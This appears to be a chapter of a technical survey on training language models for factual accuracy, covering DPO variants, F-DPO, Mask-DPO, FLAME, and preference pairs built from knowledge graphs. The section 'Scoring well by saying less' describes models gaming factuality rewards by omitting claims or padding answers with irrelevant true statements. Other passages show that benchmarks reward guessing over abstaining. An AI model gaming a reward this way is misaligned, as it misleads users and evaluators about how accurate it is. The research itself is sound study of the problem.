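Researchers have proposed many variants of DPO, with modest results. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared plain DPO with nine earlier variants on two 8-billion-parameter models. It used AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers, with a correction for length. Only two of the nine variants beat plain DPO on both models. The paper's own method adjusts $\beta$ during training, because DPO's updates weaken as the margin grows. It raised the win rate from 19.2% to 22.7% on Llama 3 and from 17.2% to 22.1% on Qwen3.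 *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends DPO from pairs to ranked sets of answers, arranged in a "preference graph". Its links run from better answers to worse ones, so it is not a knowledge graph and contains no facts about the world. Factuality-aware versions of DPO instead change the pairs or the loss so that truth counts separately from preference.

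## Preference data that favour true answers

Reward models and DPO reproduce whatever pattern the preference labels contain. If labellers often pick a false answer because it reads better, training makes false answers more likely. Since 2023, researchers have tried to prevent this by having software check the answers and mark the truer one as chosen. Many of these checkers compare answers with reference text such as Wikipedia, while others rely on a language model's own judgement.

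### Why labels can favour false answers

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, cite an earlier finding that professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check one biography written by a model, and that checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000. Raters who compare hundreds of answers cannot spend that long on each, so they judge answers partly by how they read.

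*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) hypothesizes that people more readily believe statements that sound confident, and that complex language makes a writer seem knowledgeable. Studies of speech have similarly found that style and tone affect how much listeners trust a speaker. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback on generated text, notes that such biases can mislead most or all annotators, so hiring more of them does not help.

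*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) cites evidence that annotators of preference data often overlook factual errors, even when their instructions mention them, because they make one overall judgement from many considerations.

Raters may also favour answers that agree with their own beliefs, though the evidence is less direct. Olmo 3 agreed with users' mistakes more often after DPO, but its preference labels came from models rather than people.

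### The effect on accuracy

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured how ordinary alignment affects the factual accuracy of Llama-2 70B. They trained the model with SFT on answers written by people, then with DPO on pairs of answers that the model itself had labelled for helpfulness. At each stage they asked it for biographies of 183 people and scored the biographies with FActScore, an automatic tool that splits an answer into individual claims and checks each against Wikipedia.

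| Model | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | FActScore (share true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with examples in the prompt | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| After SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| After SFT and DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own aligned version | 23.4 | 43.6 | 33.2% |

DPO made the biographies 22% longer and added more than twice as many false claims as true ones. A GPT-4 judge nevertheless preferred the DPO model to the SFT model in 72.9% of comparisons on general instructions. The share of true claims fell in the biographies, but on fact-seeking questions from those instructions it rose from 38.6% to 41.6% with DPO. The number of false claims per answer to these questions also rose.

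### Pairs from automatic fact checks

Tian and colleagues replaced human raters with an automated fact-checker. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to generate ten biographies for each of 296 people, and GPT-3.5 to split each biography into individual claims. A smaller model judged whether Wikipedia supported each claim, and a biography's score was the fraction of its claims that were supported. For each person, the researchers compared all 45 possible pairs of biographies, labelled the higher-scoring one in each pair as the chosen answer, and dropped ties. They built a second set of pairs in the same way from answers to medical questions.

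Another method scored claims without Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, the Llama model answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group of matching ones. If 18 of 20 answers to "Where was Marie Curie born?" were "Warsaw", the score would be 0.9. A biography that said she was born in Paris would also get 0.9 for that claim, because the score measures the model's confidence in its most common answer. The score therefore depends more on how consistently the model answers questions about a subject than on what the biography states.

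DPO on each kind of pair gave these average counts for Llama-2 7B:

| Training | True, biographies | False, biographies | True, medical | False, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.19 | 5.19 | 11.75 | 6.75 |
| DPO, Wikipedia checks | 17.06 | 2.00 | 12.53 | 3.47 |
| DPO, model's confidence | 11.31 | 2.06 | 11.41 | 4.80 |

Training with Wikipedia checks increased the number of true claims and reduced the number of false ones. Training with confidence scores mainly removed false claims, along with a few true ones. FActScore had been used both to label the training data and to measure the results, so Tian and colleagues also asked people to check answers from the older Llama-1 7B. These reviewers rated 58% of the statements in its biographies as accurate after SFT and 85% after DPO with Wikipedia checks. For medical answers, accuracy rose by 18 points in the human ratings and by 27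 points in FActScore, so the gain was real but smaller than the automatic score indicated.

Ye and colleagues deal with unreliable checkers by scoring pairs of summaries with two imperfect measures and keeping only the pairs on which both measures agree. The summaries in each pair come from the same model's most probable outputs and differ by only a few words, so style is less likely to influence the label.

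### Chosen answers the model could not have written

Preference training can make a model's answers less accurate when the chosen answers were written with retrieved documents. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with Llama-2 7B, 39.1% of the claims in the model's biographies were true when it wrote unaided, and 55.4% when it had retrieved documents. They then ran DPO with the document-assisted biographies as chosen answers and the unaided ones as rejected. The share of true claims fell to 23.5%, and the average number of false claims per biography rose from 22.0 to 34.9. When both answers came from the unaided model and FActScore picked the better one, the share of true claims rose from 39.1% to 41.6%.

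They attribute this to the assisted biographies containing facts the model doesn't know. Training on them teaches the model to write similarly specific statements, which it has to invent when it doesn't have the documents. In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same with a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its score on their own test fell from 49.2% to 39.4% when the chosen answers drew on a reference document. Chosen answers with facts from a knowledge graph could carry the same risk.

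Lin and colleagues built a method called FLAME on this finding. The model first sorts instructions into those that need factual answers and those that don't, such as requests for stories. During SFT, it learns from its own sampled answers to the factual instructions and from human answers to the others. DPO then uses ordinary helpfulness pairs together with pairs ranked by a separate factuality score. The researchers discard a factuality pair if its two answers differ too much in helpfulness.

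With FLAME, 47.9% of the claims in the 70-billion-parameter model's biographies were true, compared with 42.3% after ordinary alignment, and a judge found the two versions about equally helpful. A model trained with DPO on factuality pairs alone won only 40.8% of comparisons with the ordinary DPO model. The pretrained model had a higher share of true claims than the FLAME model, at 53.1%, but wrote far fewer true claims per biography.

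### F-DPO

Factuality-aware DPO, or F-DPO, starts from an existing preference dataset and adds one label to each answer. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, set $h = 0$ if an answer is factual and $h = 1$ if it contains a hallucination. The labels determine how the method treats each pair:

| Original chosen answer | Original rejected answer | Treatment |
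|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | Ordinary DPO |
| Factual | Hallucinated | DPO with an extra margin |
| Hallucinated | Factual | Swap the answers, then add the margin |
| Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Ordinary DPO |

If raters had preferred the Curie answer with Paris in it, F-DPO would make the Warsaw answer the chosen one. Where both answers have the same label, the raters' preference stands. The loss after any swap is

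$$\mathcal{L}_{F\text{-}DPO} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta h = h_l - h_w$$

Here $m$ is the DPO margin, $\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the extra margin. The term $\Delta h$ is 1 if the chosen answer is factual and the rejected one is not, and 0 otherwise. The main experiments use $\lambda = 100$.

The strength of a DPO update is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta m)$, so it weakens as the margin $m$ grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is 0.50 at the start and 0.02 once the margin reaches 40. Subtracting 100 from the margin keeps the factor at almost 1.00 at both points, and it falls to 0.50 only when the original margin reaches 100. F-DPO therefore continues to separate true from false answers long after ordinary DPO has nearly stopped. It still acts only on the difference between the two, so the true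 answer's probability can fall, as in ordinary DPO.

The researchers took pairs from Skywork, a dataset of about 80,000 preferences from human and model judges, and had GPT-4o-mini label each answer. They added false answers by having a language model insert two or three subtle errors into correct ones. The final 45,000 pairs comprised 20,000 with one factual and one hallucinated answer, 15,000 with two factual answers, and 10,000 with two hallucinated ones. They then trained seven models and measured the hallucination rate on held-out prompts:

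| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.082 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.154 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.432 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.068 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.116 |

Ordinary DPO raised the rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO in all of them, though it left Gemma-2-2B slightly worse than before training. The margin helped more than the swaps. On Qwen3-8B, swapping alone lowered ordinary DPO's rate from 0.302 to 0.280, while the margin alone lowered it to 0.150.

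GPT-4o-mini also evaluated these results, scoring each answer from 0 to 10 for factuality, with scores below 5 counted as hallucinations. Its scores correlated well with human ratings on a sample (r = 0.8), but a model that had learned to give the kind of answers GPT-4o-mini scores highly would also do well on this test. Those scores reflect more than truth. The labelling prompt told GPT-4o-mini to mark vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated. In one example, it gave a factuality score of 9 to a refusal to help break an agency's encryption, and 1 to an answer that went along with the request, on the grounds that the answer promoted illegal acts.

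Results on tests outside the training data are more mixed. The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, has a fixed answer key, so its scores do not depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgement. On MC1, where one option is correct, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.500 before training, 0.472 after ordinary DPO and 0.585 after F-DPO. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions for which GPT-4o-mini scored the responses, hallucination rates were low from the start and most changed little. The rate for Qwen3-8B, which had improved greatly on the held-out prompts, rose from 0.017 to 0.030.

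### Mask-DPO

A label for a whole answer is crude, because most long answers mix true and false sentences. Mask-DPO, the method of Gu and colleagues, labels each sentence and leaves out those that would teach the wrong lesson:

| Sentence | Answer | Plain DPO | Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | Chosen | Raises probability | Raises probability |
| She won her second Nobel Prize in 1921. (It was 1911.) | Chosen | Raises probability | Ignores |
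| Marie Curie was born in Paris. | Rejected | Lowers probability | Lowers probability |
| She won two Nobel Prizes. | Rejected | Lowers probability | Ignores |

An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences, each given the ones before it, so the method only has to drop terms from the sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{Mask} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{i \in \text{true}(y_w)} \Delta(s_i) \;-\; \beta \sum_{j \in \text{false}(y_l)} \Delta(s_j)\Big)\Big]$$

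where $\Delta(s)$ is the change in a sentence's log-probability since training began.

Gu and colleagues sampled several answers to each of about 8,000 questions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. ANAH-v2, a model they had built to detect hallucinated sentences, labelled the answers, and for each question they paired the answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct sentences. On 177 questions about unseen topics, training with masking raised the share of correct sentences from 49.2% to 77.5%, compared with 68.4% for plain DPO on the same data. ANAH-v2 produced both these scores and the training labels. On FActScore, which was not used in training, the answers scored 19.4% before training and 25.6% after, compared with 23.4% for plain DPO. Masking therefore helps on both measures, but the total gain is 28 points on ANAH-v2 and 6 on FActScore.

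### A graph of topics inside the model

Gu and colleagues found that covering more topics helped more than adding questions on the same ones. One question on each of 2,682 topics gave a score of 69.0%, while three questions on each of 894 topics, the same amount of data, gave 65.0%. They conjecture that a pretrained model holds a graph whose nodes are topics, linked more closely the more the model associates them. The model would then hallucinate by confusing a topic with a neighbouring one, as when it attributes another physicist's work to Curie. Training that corrects this confusion on one topic should also help with nearby ones. Unlike Wikidata, this graph would have no named relations, only degrees of closeness.

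To test this, they divided the training topics into those nearest to and farthest from the test topics. When they measured distance with Llama's internal representations, training on the near group gave 73.4% and on the far group 68.9%. With a general-purpose text representation from OpenAI, the difference was only 0.9 points, and two randomly chosen groups differed by 0.6. A second model, InternLM2-7B, also showed its largest difference when distance was measured with its own representations. The benefit of training does seem to spread more to topics that the model itself represents as similar. This doesn't establish that these similarities form a graph, because any continuous measure of similarity would predict the same result.

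Gu and colleagues also let the model answer each question up to 256 times and kept the best answer. The trained model led the untrained one by 70.7% to 47.8% with one try, and by 94.1% to 81.0% with 256. They take the lead at 256 tries as evidence that training changed what the model knows, whereas in *DeepSeekMath* reinforcement learning mainly made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. But the lead shrank from 23 points to 13. The score is also the proportion of correct sentences, so a model that had only learned to leave out doubtful sentences would keep a lead too. Both experiments used ANAH-v2 to judge the answers, and the conjecture remains plausible but unproven.

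### Failure outside the training domain

Biographies are a narrow kind of text, and a model that has learned to write accurate ones may not become more accurate in general. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on 2,777 pairs of biographies ranked by FActScore, then tested it on other tasks:

| Test | Before | After DPO | After DPO with atomic pairs |
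|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 86.4% | 91.9% | 90.7% |
| Open-ended questions | 69.1% | 72.3% | 69.5% |
| Questions with a false premise | 82.9% | 56.0% | 67.3% |
| Short factual questions | 74.3% | 70.2% | 77.3% |

A question with a false premise might ask why Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and a good answer points out that she didn't. Training on biographies lowered the model's score on such questions by 27 points. The effect depends on the model, and Llama-2-7B-Chat's score on the same test rose from 23.0% to 36.2%.

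Yuan and colleagues attribute the weak results to training that changed the models too little. They compared each token's rank among the model's predictions before and after training, and found about three times as many shifts in biographies as in answers to open-ended questions. However, they made this comparison with Llama-2 on questions where it had improved, so it does not explain why Llama-3 got so much worse on false premises. That decline looks more like a harmful change than a lack of change.

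Their remedy, atomic preference tuning, adds pairs about single facts. ChatGPT extracts individual claims from the biographies, and the model judges each one true or false several times. The researchers set aside claims that the model always or never judges correctly. For the rest, a correct verdict becomes the chosen answer and an incorrect one the rejected answer. Adding 2,063 such pairs recovered part of the loss on false premises and all of the loss on short questions, but the average over the four tests was still 76.2%, against 78.2% for the untrained model. KTO and CPO, two alternatives to DPO, reached averages of 80.9% and 81.9% with the same added pairs. When Yuan and colleagues instead added pairs from a trivia dataset, short answers improved but accuracy on false premises fell to 50.2% with DPO.

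### Scoring well by saying less

A score that measures the share of claims that are true can rise because an answer makes fewer claims. After Mask-DPO, the FActScore of Llama's biographies rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. The number of false claims per biography roughly halved, from 31.6 to 15.2, but the number of true claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2.

The risk is greater in reinforcement learning, where the model can keep adjusting its answers to suit the reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe two ways of gaming a factuality score. A model can give only the few facts it is sure of, or it can fill its answer with true statements about something else. Asked who Leon Wildes is, one of their early models replied that he is an immigration attorney and went on to list correct facts about immigration law. Their reward therefore has three parts:

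$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ is the number that web searches support. The last term adds $\mu$ if a language model judges the answer better than one from the original model. An answer in the wrong format receives −1 instead.

Take a short answer with nine claims, all true, and a long one with 50 claims, of which 45 are true. Leaving out the relevance term, their rewards are:

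| Answer | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 claims true | 0.900 | 0.923 | 1.130 |
| 45 of 50 claims true | 0.882 | 0.921 | 1.265 |

The short answer wins when only precision counts, and the long one wins clearly at the highest weight on detail.

They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering, then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 questions. Checking an answer had previously taken about two minutes, which is too slow for a method that scores every new answer. By running the steps in parallel they cut this to under five seconds. The table gives averages over six tests of long answers, with GPT-4o deciding how often the trained model's answer beat the original's:

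| Reward | Claims that are true | True claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The reward with precision and detail (λ = 0.01) produced the highest share of true claims but the least helpful answers, because the model added true but irrelevant statements. The relevance term corrected this but lowered precision by a few points. For their main model, Chen and colleagues rewarded precision and relevance but not detail. DPO on pairs ranked for precision reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but won only 37.8% of comparisons. The evaluation used different models from those that supplied the reward,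 which makes simple overfitting to one judge less likely, but no people checked the answers.

### Abstention and guessing

Sometimes the right response is to say less, or to say "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that pretraining makes such errors unavoidable for arbitrary facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

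Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, so guessing beats abstaining whenever $p > 0$. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent benchmarks that score this way, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

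Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. On the remaining 40, one model abstains and the other guesses, getting four right. The guesser scores 64 to the abstaining model's 60 despite making 36 false statements where the abstaining model makes none, so developers who choose models by this score will choose the guesser.

This scoring also affects training. In the earlier GRPO example, where only "Poland" earned a reward, "I don't know" would get the same negative advantage as "France", so training would discourage both equally.

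A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points, guessing pays only when

$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With $k = 1$, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with $k = 3$ only if it is more than 75% sure. If the four answers in the GRPO example are "Poland", "France", "France" and "I don't know", with rewards of 1, −1, −1 and 0, their advantages are +1.51, −0.90, −0.90 and +0.30. Training now favours the right answer most, then abstention, then the wrong answer. If the penalty is too heavy, the model may stop offering facts that it could recall on some attempts.

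The penalty for a mistake should depend on how much harm the mistake does, and a model lacks that information unless someone supplies it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) again trace the problem to tests that reward accuracy alone. They propose "open-rubric" evaluations, in which the question states the penalty for errors. Such a test shows whether a model abstains more when the penalty is higher. They suggest converting existing benchmarks to this form, since separate hallucination tests rarely appear on the leaderboards that developers follow.

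### Accuracy and the share of questions attempted

Once a model can abstain, a single accuracy figure no longer describes it. Here are invented results for a model before and after factuality training, on 100 questions:

| | Attempted | Right | Wrong | Accuracy on attempted questions | Right answers out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| After | 70 | 56 | 14 | 80% | 56% |

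Accuracy on attempted questions has risen by 20 points, while accuracy on all questions has fallen by 4. Reporting only accuracy on attempted questions would hide the loss of right answers, and could make a model that attempted a single easy question look perfect. The drop in false answers from 40 to 14 would be hidden if only accuracy on all questions were reported. Readers can calculate the shares of right and false answers if they have both the share of questions attempted and the accuracy on those questions.

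Neither figure shows whether the model has forgotten anything, because it may still be able to produce the four missing right answers but now decline to give them. Researchers can check by requiring it to answer the 30 questions it declined and comparing the results with its answers before training.

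## Preference pairs built from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph can supply both answers in a preference pair. The preferred answer states a triple from the graph, and the rejected answer is the same sentence with one entity replaced to make it false. A program can generate millions of these pairs without human comparisons. The accuracy of the labels depends on the graph, the choice of replacement, and whether names are matched to the right entities.

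### From a path to a pair

To build a pair, a program picks a triple or a path from the graph and fills a sentence template with its entities to make the chosen answer. It then replaces an entity to make the rejected answer. For example, the path from Marie Curie through Warsaw to Poland might fill the template "[Person] was born in [city], which is the capital of [country]." For the rejected answer, the program replaces Warsaw with Paris and looks up the country again, which gives France. A developer then trains the model on both answers with DPO or a similar loss. Because the answers have the same length and tone, the model cannot learn to prefer one for its style.

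The replacement largely determines what the pair teaches:

| Replacement for Warsaw | Claim about Curie's birthplace | Value as a rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | Meaningless | None |
| Lima | False and implausible | Little |
| Paris | False and plausible | High |
| The Russian Empire | True | Harmful |

Requiring the replacement to be a city rules out aspirin and the Russian Empire. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) describes such type constraints and limits on how many values a relation can have. A person is born in exactly one city, so for Curie every city other than Warsaw must be wrong. *CAKE* (2022) uses the same reasoning to generate triples that are certain to be false. This reasoning does not work for relations with several values. Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics, but replacing "Physics" with "Chemistry" gives another true statement,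 because she won both.

Implausible replacements are reliably false but teach the model little. Training could make "Lima" a thousand times less likely and leave the probability of "Paris" at 0.30. In *CoDEx*, Safavi and Koutra (2020) measured how much easier random replacements are to spot. They trained five embedding models, which represent entities and relations as lists of numbers and score how well a triple fits, on triples from Wikidata. The models told true triples from randomly altered ones with 97–99% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 80–84% when the false triples were ones that the models had ranked highly and the researchers had judged false by hand, such as (Frédéric Chopin, occupation, conductor).

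The hand-checking was necessary because plausible replacements are more often true. *HaSa* (2023) found that replacements a model scored highly produced far more statements that happened to be true than random replacements did. In *NegatER* (2020), people rated altered statements from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge. They judged 74.7% of randomly altered statements to be never true, but only 40.7% of those from COMET, a language model trained to write such statements. COMET's statements were also much more on topic.

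### Missing, mislinked and outdated facts

A program can look up each altered triple and discard it if the graph contains it. *AgentKGV* (2026), which trains a model to verify triples, checks its false examples against known true ones this way. The check misses altered triples that are true but missing from the graph. Safavi and Koutra use the term "open-world assumption" for the rule that an absent triple may still be true. For this reason, the survey *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) argues that graphs need explicit negative statements.

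*Validating ChatGPT Facts through RDF Knowledge Graphs and Sentence Similarity* (2023) measured coverage by comparing facts written by ChatGPT with DBpedia, a graph extracted automatically from Wikipedia. DBpedia supported 79.1% of the correct facts. The share was 82.5% for facts about people, 75.1% for events and 74.6% for places. Adding other graphs through a service called LODsyndesis raised the overall figure to 85.3%. Some of the remaining facts may be in the graphs in a form that the matching software missed.

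Triples that are present can also be wrong. Andrade, Mille and colleagues (2026), in *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation*, checked about 600,000 DBpedia triples against the types that each relation expects. The relation "occupation" expects a job, so (Ibn al-Tilmidh, occupation, Baghdad) fails. These are averages over subject categories:

| Entities | Types match | Types missing, no contradiction | Types contradict |
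|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 core encyclopedia topics | 13% | 73% | 14% |
| About 10,000 core topics | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| 1,000 random topics | 43% | 43% | 14% |

The last column is not an error rate, because true triples can fail the check and false ones can pass. (Parker Dam, river, Colorado River) is true but fails because of how DBpedia classifies dams. A triple stating that Curie was born in Paris would pass, since it has the right types. The check is more useful as a filter. Andrade and colleagues could use it to select triples with 98% precision while keeping about three-quarters of the good ones.

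Entity linking can also introduce errors. If a program links "Curie" in "Where was Curie born?" to Pierre Curie, the graph correctly gives his birthplace, Paris. The program then marks "Paris" as chosen and may well pick Warsaw as the plausible wrong answer. Every triple involved is true, but the pair is reversed for a reader who means Marie Curie. *Beyond Single-Negative Preference* (2026), which uses DPO to train a model to link names in historical texts, addresses two other failures. The right entity may be missing from the list of candidates, or the graph may have no entry for it at all. During training, the method adds a missing entity to the list, and for names that have no entry, it teaches the model to prefer "none" to every candidate. Both steps rely on labels in the training data, which a program that builds pairs from new text doesn't have.

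Facts also go out of date. A pair built before an election names the old prime minister in the chosen answer, and its rejected answer may name the politician who later wins. Marking an outdated fact as wrong can also teach the model that it was never true. Putting the date in the prompt avoids both problems, provided the graph's qualifiers record when each fact was true.

Turning triples into questions introduces further mistakes. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) checked 2,000 questions generated from triples and found that 201 were ambiguous or had no support in Wikipedia.

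### From error rates to mislabelled pairs

Suppose a relation has $m$ true tails, the graph lists a share $c$ of them, and the program picks a replacement at random from $n$ unlisted candidates. If the missing true tails are all among the candidates, the probability that a rejected answer is true is

$$b = \frac{m(1-c)}{n}$$

A scientist might have ten awards, of which the graph lists eight, close to the coverage measured for DBpedia. If the program draws from 1,000 other awards, including the two missing ones, $b$ is 2/1,000, or 0.2%. If it draws from only the 20 most plausible awards and both missing ones are among them, $b$ is 2/20, or 10%. *Bringing Light Into the Dark* (2020), a comparison of embedding models, also notes that random replacement rarely produces a true statement, because false triples vastly outnumber true ones.

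Let $a$ be the probability that the chosen answer is false, because of a wrong triple, a wrong link or an outdated fact. With $a = 5\%$ and $b = 10\%$, and assuming the two kinds of error are independent, 10,000 pairs divide as follows:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Pairs | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | 8,550 | Favours the truth |
| True | True | 950 | Pushes down a true answer |
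| False | False | 450 | Favours one falsehood over another |
| False | True | 50 | Favours a falsehood over the truth |

So 14.5% of the pairs train the model on something wrong, although neither error rate is above 10%. The true number of reversed pairs is probably higher because the errors are not independent. In the Pierre Curie case, a single wrong link causes errors in both answers. Longer paths are also more likely to contain errors. If each triple is wrong 5% of the time, a two-hop path contains an error 9.8% of the time and a four-hop path 18.5%.

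More data does not necessarily correct this. Many facts appear in only one pair, so thousands of correct pairs about other people cannot offset a wrong one about Curie. A small model relying on its memory also cannot reliably filter out wrong pairs. In the *AgentKGV* tests, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct judged triples with rare relations without searching for evidence, and its F1 scores for true and false triples averaged 0.656, where 1 is perfect.

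### Rejected answers written by the model

Instead of altering triples, developers can sample answers from the model and reject those that the graph does not support. The rejected answers are then mistakes the model actually makes, which is what DPO needs. But the rejection labels become less reliable as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose the graph supports 79.1% of true answers, as DBpedia did for ChatGPT, and no false ones. If the model is right 60% of the time, 12.5% of all its answers are true but unsupported and 40% are false, so 24% of the rejected answers are true. If it is right 90% of the time, that share rises to 65%.

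Strict matching against a single stored answer causes similar errors. *Automatic Question-Answer Generation for Long-Tail Knowledge* (2024) examined answers that did not match the graph's and classed 45% as wrong, 19% as differing from the stored answer only in how specific they were, and 3% as one of several right answers.

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, ran into this problem with pairs built from documents. They trained a model on text about a set of stories, then used the reference answer to each question as the chosen answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Using a language model as a judge, they found that about two-thirds of the rejected answers were factually right and differed from the chosen ones only in style. Standard DPO on these pairs did not improve accuracy.

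Their method keeps the ordinary direction for pairs with a wrong rejected answer and reverses the others. If $p$ is the share of pairs whose rejected answer really is wrong, each reversed pair gets the weight

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $p = 1/3$, the weight is 0.5. Of 300 pairs, 100 push the model towards the style of the reference answers with weight 1 and 200 push it away with weight 0.5, so the effects of style cancel and mostly the factual differences remain. This requires the difference in style to be about the same in every pair, and the cancellation is exact only at the start of training. An extra penalty applies if one of the model's correct answers becomes less likely than it was at the start.

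The method improved accuracy where standard DPO had not. On AToKE, a benchmark of facts that change over time, it reached 98.2%, with the model giving the old or new fact depending on the period in the question. The result depends on the judge, which has to mark a right answer as correct even when it is worded differently.

### KnowPAT and ranking by rule

An early method, KnowPAT, used a knowledge graph to teach a model when to rely on the triples in its prompt. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledgeable Preference Alignment for LLMs in Domain-specific Question Answering*, built it for customer questions about cloud computing products. It retrieves the $k$ triples whose text is most similar to the question and puts them in the prompt. These triples can be irrelevant even when their text is similar, since a term like "MAC" may mean a network address, a computer or a brand of lipstick.

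For each question they built two sets of four answers, ranked from best to worst:

| Rank | Style set | Knowledge set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gold answer, written by experts | Gold answer, written by experts |
| 2 | ChatGPT's answer | The model's answer with the best $k$ triples |
| 3 | ChatGLM-6B's answer | The model's answer with no triples |
| 4 | Vicuna-7B's answer | The model's answer with the next $k$ triples |

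The triples for the last answer in the knowledge set are similar enough to the question to mislead, but they don't answer it. For the question about the country of Curie's birthplace, they might include (Marie Curie, worked in, Paris) and (Paris, capital of, France).

A fixed rule sets both rankings, and nobody compares the individual answers. The researchers justify the order of the three models with public leaderboards and an expert check, and they place near-miss triples last because they found that these rarely fit the question. The rule can still be wrong for a particular question. In one of their examples, about disk errors, the best-matching triples included (EIP, used for, IP Binding), which is irrelevant to the problem. For a training question like that one, the rule would rank an answer written with irrelevant triples above one written without any triples.

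The loss adds a ranking term to SFT on the gold answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{SFT} + \frac{\lambda}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\mu_i\Big[\log(1+e^{-S_i}) + \sum_{j>i}\log(1+e^{S_j})\Big]$$

Here $S_i$ is the average log-probability per token of the answer ranked $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the ranking. Apart from the weights $\mu_i$, the formula pushes the gold answer up, and pushes the lowest-ranked answer down three times, once for each answer above it. The weight is

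$$\mu_i = \frac{S_i - S_{min}}{S_{max} - S_{min}}$$

where $S_{min}$ and $S_{max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in the set. This has an odd consequence. If the gold answer is the one the model finds least likely, its weight is zero, so its comparisons with the other answers drop out and only the SFT term still promotes it. The loss also has no reference model, so nothing in it directly limits drift from the original.

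Zhang and colleagues trained Atom-7B, a Chinese version of Llama 2, and compared KnowPAT with 15 baselines. These included untrained chat models, prompts with examples, plain SFT and other preference methods. One dataset had 8,909 questions about cloud products and a product graph. The other, RJUA-QA, had 2,132 questions about urology, with documents instead of a graph. The table includes AFT-BC, the strongest of the other methods on BLEU-1:

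| Training | BLEU-1, cloud | ROUGE-L, cloud | BLEU-1, urology | ROUGE-L, urology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.89 | 14.61 | 23.12 | 7.17 |
| DPO | 18.31 | 17.38 | 23.87 | 9.66 |
| AFT-BC | 18.39 | 17.76 | 24.43 | 7.31 |
| KnowPAT | 21.87 | 19.62 | 25.61 | 10.46 |

Both scores measure word overlap with the gold answer, which is a poor measure of whether the answer is true. For example, "Marie Curie was born in Paris" shares five of its six words with the correct sentence, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw." Human evaluators compared answers to 100 questions for each pair of methods, and they also preferred KnowPAT more often than not.

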